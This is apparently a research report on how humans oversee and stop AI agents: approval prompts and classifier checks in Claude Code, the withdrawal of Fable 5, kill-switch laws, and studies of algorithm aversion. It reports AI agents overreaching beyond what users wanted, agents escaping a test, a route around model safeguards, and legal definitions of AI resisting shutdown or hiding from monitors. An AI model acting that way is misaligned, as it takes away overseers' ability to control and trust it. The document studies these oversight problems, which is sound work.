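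A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve prompts without reading them carefully. If 97% of proposed actions are harmless, a careful reader should approve about 97% of them. Anthropic notes that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they push back on larger questions. But a plan is partly a matter of preference, so people would reject plans more often than individual actions even if they read every prompt carefully.

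Planting a dangerous action is a better way to test approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run the command, because only the displayed text had changed.

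The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is good evidence for fatigue, but even testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the commands, so much of the failure must be because they were inattentive from the start or didn't recognize the danger.

The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they worked in an environment built for the study and none of their own projects were at risk. A programmer responsible for a company's customer records might read the prompts more carefully. The experiment shows that an approval prompt can be a very weak safeguard, but the share of dangerous commands people catch may differ from 13.6% when they are doing their own work.

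Users have found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for better supervision because it includes a test with known dangerous actions. Both could still be true, since experienced users may be good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood a long task but poor at spotting one bad command among a hundred routine ones. Interrupting the agent can help when it has misunderstood a long task, but is little use against a command that deletes a database in under a second. A person or an automated system has to check such a command before it runs.

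### Replacing the person with an automated check

Anthropic responded by giving most of the checking to software. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, reviews risky types of action before the program carries them out. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

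When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can interrupt at any time. For most actions, auto mode therefore moves the user from in the loop (approving each action) to on the loop (supervising and able to step in).

In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have blocked 943, or just under 90%. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer as inattentive as the testers would allow a dangerous action about every six days, while a classifier that blocks 89% would allow one about every 45 days.

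The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

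The classifier works in two stages, a fast filter and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but would have blocked 850 of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the slower review cut those wrongful blocks to 40 but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in order to interrupt users less, which is reasonable if they would otherwise switch off the checks altogether.

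Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or in how careful they were, and an AI model graded the harm. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but these limits make it weaker evidence than it first appears.

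Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It says customers in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. About 6% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent, and 19% succeeded when that model ran with full access. These figures cover deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how well either company's check catches an agent's own mistakes.

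Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. It wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. But many people who believe they check carefully are probably like the testers.

Another way to reduce prompts is to limit what the agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in its own workspace but blocks network access by default. Anthropic found that this cut prompts by 84% in internal use. An action inside the sandbox can do less damage, so it needs less supervision, and users may give more attention to the few prompts that remain. The limits also hold when nobody is watching. But many useful tasks require access to the network or other systems, and every exception weakens the protection.

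### What developers disclose about stopping

Claude Code is unusually well documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could work autonomously but had no documented way to pause or stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six fell into neither group.

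Staufer and colleagues may have missed some controls, because they relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments. Even if an agent has a stop control they missed, it is of little help to a user who can't find out how to use it. A documented stop may also work poorly, as Yue found.

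The controls varied with the type of agent:

- Coding agents that run from a command line asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as editing files.
- Some browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two of the five, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, offered no easy way to steer them once they had started.
- Many business agents started automatically, for example when an email arrived, and ran without anyone involved. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the agent from use.

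A control that stops every agent at once also interrupts the ones that are working properly. Suppose a company has one agent that answers customers, one that pays suppliers and one that schedules repairs. If the payment agent starts paying invoices twice, using the control would also leave customers without answers and delay repairs. This gives the manager a reason to hesitate while the duplicate payments continue. A separate stop for each agent would remove that reason.

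### Withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone

A developer can stop all agents that use one of its models by withdrawing the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the country. The company had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

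The order didn't require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, which left no time to build a nationality check.

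The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had seen only a narrow example, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government didn't publish its evidence.

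Even if the danger was serious, the stop was poorly matched to it. Withdrawing the model cut off Americans whom the order didn't cover, along with everyone who was using it harmlessly. The order as written would also have been too narrow, because an American could have used the same method to get around the safeguards.

A broad stop can still be the right choice in an emergency, as it would have been at Knight Capital. A more precise stop for Fable 5 would have needed preparation, and checking every user's nationality would have meant collecting a great deal of personal information in advance. The disruption from a broad stop also depends on how long it lasts, and the Fable 5 stop lasted more than two weeks for the public.

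Withdrawing a model doesn't delete an agent's unfinished files, stop its background processes or revoke its credentials. An agent halfway through a task with Fable 5 would have lost its model, but a user could have connected it to another model and continued with the same credentials.

Anthropic restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, after training a classifier to block the method that had worried the government. This fix was much narrower than the withdrawal. Perez argues that the term "kill switch", used in the title of the AI Kill Switch Act introduced in Congress that month, makes stopping AI sound like a purely technical problem. Someone also has to decide what evidence justifies a stop and when the system may restart, and Perez finds that current rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect the restart.

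## Why developers leave overrides out or oppose rules requiring them

When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, the company used its existing means of withdrawing the model but objected to the government's grounds. According to Perez, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company can therefore be willing to build a stop and still object to someone else's power to use it, or to the wording of a rule that requires it.

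### Companies' motives

Developers and their allies have openly cited fear of liability and loss of control over released software. Speed, labor cost and fear of looking unreliable are motives mostly inferred from what companies have done.

**Speed** is a plausible motive wherever a machine has to wait for a person. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and each approval takes ten seconds, the user spends about 33 minutes a day on approvals. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it cited approval fatigue, but it also stood to gain from faster work. The change removed most of the user's routine chances to veto an action but kept the ability to interrupt.

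**Labor cost** matters most when each machine needs its own supervisor. At $25 an hour, supervising one machine around the clock costs $219,000 a year. If each supervisor can watch 50 machines, the cost falls to $4,380 per machine. Uber saved on wages when it went from two safety drivers per test car to one, whether or not that was its reason.

Stopping a system can also create work for the company that runs it. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, would have required companies to stop a companion chatbot from replying to a user who expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator reviewed the conversation, so a company with millions of users would have needed moderators day and night.

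**Liability** came up often in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. That July, Fortune (2024) reported that opponents said the bill had left developers afraid of being liable for how customers used or modified their models. A letter published by House Science Committee Democrats warned that such liability would make big companies less willing to release models that smaller companies depend on. Separately from these opponents' concern, a developer might reasonably fear that having a stop would expose it to blame for not using it.

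**Loss of control over released software** is partly technical. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computer, and the developer can't switch it off. Bengio (2024) gives the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. This broke the developer's terms of use, but the developer couldn't take the model back. A rule requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban the release of weights.

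There is much less evidence that companies leave out overrides because they **fear looking unreliable**. The nearest case is Boeing's reluctance to describe MCAS as a new function, but according to the minutes, Boeing was concerned about certification and training, not appearances. Some advocates of shutdown rules expect stop controls to help sales. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't, but he offers no sales evidence.

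### The moral crumple zone

A company may also have a reason to keep a person beside a machine even if that person can do very little, because the person can take the blame for an accident, which protects the company and the machine's reputation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

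After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's idea only partly fits the case. Uber's decisions had made a crash more likely, but the operator could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road.

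Having a human operator doesn't always protect the company from liability. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million, even though the driver had admitted to reaching for a dropped phone. The protection is also weaker when the operator is an employee, since US employers usually have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work. A company gains more if the person blamed is a customer or works for one.

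In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list the purposes a person can serve in an automated process, including correcting the machine, absorbing liability, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. They want lawmakers to decide which purpose the person should serve and to give that person the means to fulfill it. Otherwise a company can comply with an oversight rule by appointing someone with no power, so its support for "human oversight" is weak evidence that it supports a working override.

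### The EU's stop button

The best-known legal requirement for an AI stop is in the European Union's AI Act and applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Under paragraph 4(e), people must be able to interrupt such a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Paragraph 4(d) also requires a veto, the ability to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

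The Act requires the *provider*, usually the developer, to supply a system that can be stopped and to explain the oversight measures in its instructions. The *deployer*, such as an employer that buys the software, must assign people to use those measures. Perez notes that no public authority may operate the stop. Authorities can, however, order a company to withdraw or recall a system, and the European Commission can do the same with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

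Providers have some room to argue about what they must do. They must enable the stop "as appropriate and proportionate". They may build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The duty to provide a stop doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also moved machinery out of the second group, so AI in industrial machines falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which has its own rules on emergency stops.

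The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, but developers still have no official European standard under the Act for designing a stop. The delay covers all the main high-risk requirements, so it isn't evidence of opposition to stops in particular.

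The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the rules apply may keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without a stop control. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

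### Seven of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Most of those seven apply to a service or a license. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else. Just three laws provide a way to stop a system in operation:

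| Law | Who has to act | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider supplies the stop; the deployer's staff use it | No public authority |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Anyone who receives a shutdown request, unless they have good cause to refuse | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | The responsible state agencies |

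Under the Korean law, an agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build one.

The proportion depends on what Perez counted. Thirteen of the 40 are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and another nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks, most of them voluntary. Without these, the figure is seven of 18, still a minority. The survey also leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving, so it omits Germany's rule that a technical supervisor must be able to deactivate a robotaxi.

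### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. This meant halting the training, the model, and every copy or modified version, but only those "controlled by" the developer. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

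Most of the big companies that took a position opposed the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, and Meta as having "concerns". Other developers belonged to trade groups that lobbied against it, though members don't necessarily share their group's view. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that by the time of the veto, OpenAI had also come out against the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, cautiously supported it.

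In an August 2024 essay in Fortune, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the shutdown control itself, calling it a "kill switch" and arguing that developers would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might delete. Carnegie Endowment (2024) adds that Li expected academic and public research to suffer most, and that she was reportedly developing an AI startup. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* also described the shutdown control as a burden on open-source developers.

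Bengio replied that the duty covered only models under the developer's control, and that legislators had limited it this way so that open-source developers could comply. Marcus made the same point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. The final text supports them, because it would not have required anyone to delete a copy on someone else's computer. Li's concern is more persuasive for a startup that uses a model running on the developer's own servers, since a full shutdown would end the startup's access. But that risk exists without any law, as Fable 5's customers found in 2026.

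The exception made the rule workable by leaving out the models that are hardest to stop. Open-source developers would still have had other duties, including taking reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Bengio himself expected that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. The difficulty of meeting these duties is a more serious objection than the one about the kill switch. A coalition letter about an earlier version of the bill, published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), called the bill's effect a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier.

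Other critics objected to the bill's wording. A letter published by Mozilla (2024) said the "reasonable assurance" standard was open-ended and developers could not responsibly certify the outcomes it required. The version that passed three weeks later addressed part of this complaint by requiring "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard, instead. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the Foundation for American Innovation, which called the measures "ostensibly reasonable" and the enforcement "chillingly vague".

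Some objections to SB 1047 were too general to show what the objector thought of requiring a way to shut down a model. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and create arbitrary obstacles. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, noted in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter didn't criticize any provision. He concluded that OpenAI seemed to accept the bill's core provisions, including the ability to shut down a model in its possession. He may be right, but a company may also keep quiet about a provision it dislikes if opposing it would look bad.

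In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in risky settings, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. He never mentioned the bill's shutdown requirement, and he agreed that California needed safety protocols before a catastrophe happened. He also noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him an economic reason for caution.

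SB 53, which California passed a year later, left out the shutdown duty. Under that law and New York's RAISE Act, developers must report certain critical incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls. Perez notes that neither law gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's legislature removed a manual override requirement from the Right to Compute Act before passing it. The act, signed in April 2025, limits the state's power to restrict people's lawful use of computing. Under the original bill, a company deploying AI to control critical infrastructure would also have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time.

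The enacted version instead requires the company to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account a recognized framework, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST. The NIST framework calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate an AI system, but it is voluntary, so an operator in Montana may not have to provide an override.

Comparing the two texts doesn't show who asked for the change. Operators may have found the requirement too expensive, or lawmakers may have thought it out of place in a bill meant to restrict regulation.

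### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) goes further than SB 1047 because it would let the government order an AI system stopped. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

| | SB 1047, as passed | AI Kill Switch Act, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions | Systems developed with computing power worth over $100 million |
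| Companies covered | Those that train the models | Those that offer the system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Required ability | A full shutdown of training and of the copies that the developer controls | Stopping the system from producing output, cutting off all or some users, and shutting it down |
| Who decides to stop | The developer | The developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security in an emergency |

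The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- The AI interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
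- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The fourth definition is so broad that, read literally, it might include a coding agent that skips a failed check to finish a software release. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a model over a minor lapse. Still, a developer could reasonably want a clearer threshold.

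The bill may also fail to cover the two incidents its sponsors use to justify it. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they say the bill addresses OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5. But the bill's definition excludes incidents within structured testing, and the attack began in an internal test. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped. The concern with Fable 5 was that users could get around its safeguards, which doesn't clearly match any of the four kinds of incident in the definition.

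A company could be penalized up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Either maximum would exceed the daily AI revenue of a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, which is about $1.4 million. For a company earning $50 billion a year, $20 million is about 15% of a day's revenue. If a shutdown would cost such a company most of its sales, paying the penalty could be cheaper than obeying, though the government could also go to court.

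The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could turn to a federal appeals court. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records and notify users where practicable. This is a clearer process than Anthropic had in June, when the government relied on an unpublished export-control order. But the bill doesn't limit how long an order can last or specify when a system may restart.

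Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. As of early October, it was with a House subcommittee and had no other cosponsors, according to Perez. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that even if the bill passed, the government would depend on companies to carry out a shutdown.

### What the objections are about

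Developers have shown some support for stopping AI, though usually on their own terms. In August 2026, OpenAI paused any internal work with its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security controls, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had rolled back some training in February and frozen parts of it in April, which it hadn't announced at the time. Both companies made these decisions themselves. Microsoft's internal AI standard requires staff to make sure overseers can understand when and how to interrupt a system.

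Developers have shown less support for a legal duty. Anthropic and Musk backed SB 1047 with reservations. Anthropic also accepts in principle that governments should have the power to block unsafe deployments, but its conditions leave it plenty of room to oppose a particular bill. The supporters that Lieu's office lists for the AI Kill Switch Act are all advocacy groups, though the absence of AI developers from the list doesn't mean they oppose the bill.

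The public objections mostly concern liability, vague wording, and the effect on open models. Few critics of SB 1047 argued that a company shouldn't be able to shut down a model on its own servers. A company that hosts a model already needs to be able to cut off customers who abuse it or don't pay, so the bill's shutdown requirement would have required these companies to build little beyond what they already had.

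Government power to order a stop is a separate source of conflict. Anthropic complied with the Fable 5 order but disputed the evidence behind it, and OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. Both companies objected to how the government had used its influence.

Public statements may not reveal a company's motives, because it can emphasize its most respectable objection and leave the rest to a trade group. A better test would be a clearly worded bill that required only the ability to stop a system, exempted released weights and gave the government no power to order a shutdown. If developers opposed that bill, it would be much harder to attribute their opposition to anything except the override. Montana's original clause came close to this, but it applied to the companies that run infrastructure, and lawmakers removed it.

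## How users and workers respond when an override is removed or limited

Developers have mostly objected to the terms on which others might stop their systems, while users and workers more often object to having no say over a system at all. Psychologists have studied this second objection in experiments, counting the people who accept a system as well as those who complain.

### Losing faith in a better forecaster

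*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each applicant and predicted how well that person had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Others saw the results of their own forecasts, of both, or of neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus for forecasting the next ten applicants would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Participants who chose the model could not change its forecasts.

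People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate than human ones. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% more in a second task about airline passengers. Participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

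Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

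This algorithm aversion isn't a general dislike of algorithms, since participants who hadn't seen the model's results were often happy to rely on it.

### A small power to adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked people to predict students' percentile ranks on a math test, told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and offered the model on different terms.

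| What participants could do if they chose the model | Share choosing it, first experiment (288 people) | Share choosing it, second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% | Not tested |
| Change every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Change every forecast by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
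| Change every forecast by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

Lowering the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 on how much people could change the model's forecasts made no detectable difference to their willingness to use the model. People also changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, averaging 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.33 when it was 2.

In a third experiment, 818 people worked under assigned terms, learned how large their errors had been, and then chose terms for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without any changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been required to accept its forecasts as they were. Having an override apparently made people more willing to give it up, but those without one had received no feedback on their own forecasting, which may have left them overconfident.

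People often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they change them, but letting them make limited changes can still improve accuracy because fewer people reject the algorithm altogether. In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people using their own forecasts, 18.2 for those using the model alone and 17.9 for those making limited changes to the model's forecasts. If these errors held in the first experiment, the overall error would be about 22.5 if 32% of people accepted a fixed model and the rest relied on themselves, and about 19.5 if 76% accepted an adjustable one.

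People want to be able to adjust another person's forecasts as well as a model's. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered participants another person's forecasts, permission to adjust them raised the share who accepted them from 21% to 41%. For a model's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%, almost the same increase.

Later experiments have repeated the main result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. About 51% chose to use a model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 74% when they could change each forecast by up to 50 bikes. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Acceptance was 64% with the graphs and 60% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. A study of this size could easily miss a small benefit,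 and participants may not have looked closely at the graphs, but the result gives little support to the idea that explanations can replace control.

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also confirmed that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its output a little. Letting them influence its inputs had much less effect. But the spare parts chain's merchants raised profits by changing an algorithm's inputs, so the kind of control that most increases acceptance may not be the kind people use best.

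### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found people leaning the other way. They asked participants for an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise the estimate. They then calculated the *weight on advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues measured how much weight people give to advice. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and settles on 156.5 has moved halfway toward the advice, which counts as a weight of 0.5. In the first experiment, all 202 participants received the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The pattern was similar for predictions about pop songs and romantic attraction. When Logg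 and colleagues asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average predicted that participants would give more weight to advice from people.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because the participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants were also more likely to choose the algorithm over another participant (88%) than over themselves (66%). Some apparent aversion to algorithms is probably just confidence in one's own judgment.

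Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, removed that confidence from the comparison by having 292 people choose between a statistical model and another person, and telling them that the two were equally accurate. Participants chose the model 66% of the time even when they had to accept its answer unseen, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. The override therefore made people more willing to choose the model, but by much less than in the original experiments. Participants who could adjust the model's recommendations were less likely to correct the ones with the largest errors.

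People don't always stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make an error. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had participants forecast river levels over ten rounds and made the first piece of advice badly wrong. They didn't find that people turned against an algorithm more than against a human expert, and reliance on the algorithm grew faster than reliance on the expert over the later rounds. The study had only 87 participants, so it is weak evidence against aversion. But people at work use the same software for months, and the study's repeated rounds are closer to that than the single decisions tested in most of the other experiments.

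Two large reviews suggest that how people respond to AI depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, one person's response to AI would be less favorable than another's response to the human alternative about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that consumers' resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

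The other review covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task, such as forecasting sales, didn't call for a personal approach. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions must be met. So a patient might agree that a program is more accurate than a doctor and still want the doctor to decide.

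Experts seem harder to persuade than other people. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they forecast less accurately than ordinary participants who had received advice from an algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and that experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI.

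### Control, distrust, responsibility and jobs

People can object to losing an override for different reasons. One reason is a simple wish for control. The adjustment experiments are the best evidence for this, since participants valued being able to make even a change too small to correct most of the model's errors.

One possible reason people distrust an algorithm after an error is that they think it can't learn from its mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers often assume this, wrongly, and that pointing out that an algorithm does learn made people more willing to use it.

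Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti offer a rival explanation, which Chicago Booth summarizes. People may notice the first unit of error much more than the tenth, so they gamble on a forecaster who is sometimes nearly perfect. Suppose disappointment equals the square root of the error. A model that is always off by 10 then disappoints by about 3.2. A person who is off by 1 half the time and by 21 the other half disappoints by about 2.8 on average, despite being less accurate overall. Someone who reacts this way would prefer the person even without believing that machines can't learn.

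Unlike the participants in most experiments, workers have professional responsibilities that give them a reason to want to keep the override. A nurse who will answer for a patient's treatment has good reason to want authority over it. Removing the override but leaving the nurse responsible would put the nurse in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

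**Job protection** can lead workers to overuse an override as well as to defend it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model in which workers sometimes overrule an algorithm they know is more accurate, because relying on it suggests to an employer that they have little skill of their own. Albright's bail judges had the opposite incentive, because following the algorithm let them share the blame for a mistake. Workers may be more likely to defer to an algorithm when their employer is more likely to punish a bad result than to question why it still needs them.

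Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model when it competed against a stranger than when it competed against them. This is weak evidence of how workers respond to the threat of losing a job, because the comparison was between separate studies and participants risked losing only a small forecasting game.

These reasons call for different remedies. Being able to make small adjustments may satisfy someone who wants a say, but it does little for a doctor who needs to overrule a dangerous recommendation. A more accurate system could reduce distrust but make workers more afraid for their jobs.

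### The seat-belt interlock

The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a US government rule that took effect in August 1973 for all 1974-model passenger vehicles. A car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were latched or extended by more than four inches. A warning sounded if someone unfastened a belt during the trip.

Drivers had commonly silenced earlier seat belt reminders by fastening the belt behind the seat or knotting it so that it couldn't retract, and the regulator wanted to prevent both.

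The seat belt interlock increased belt use, according to research cited by Marist Poll, but many drivers felt controlled. Only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts at the time, so most new-car buyers had to form a new habit. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet predicted a backlash and called the system an apparent invasion of privacy and freedom of choice. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw says that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor.

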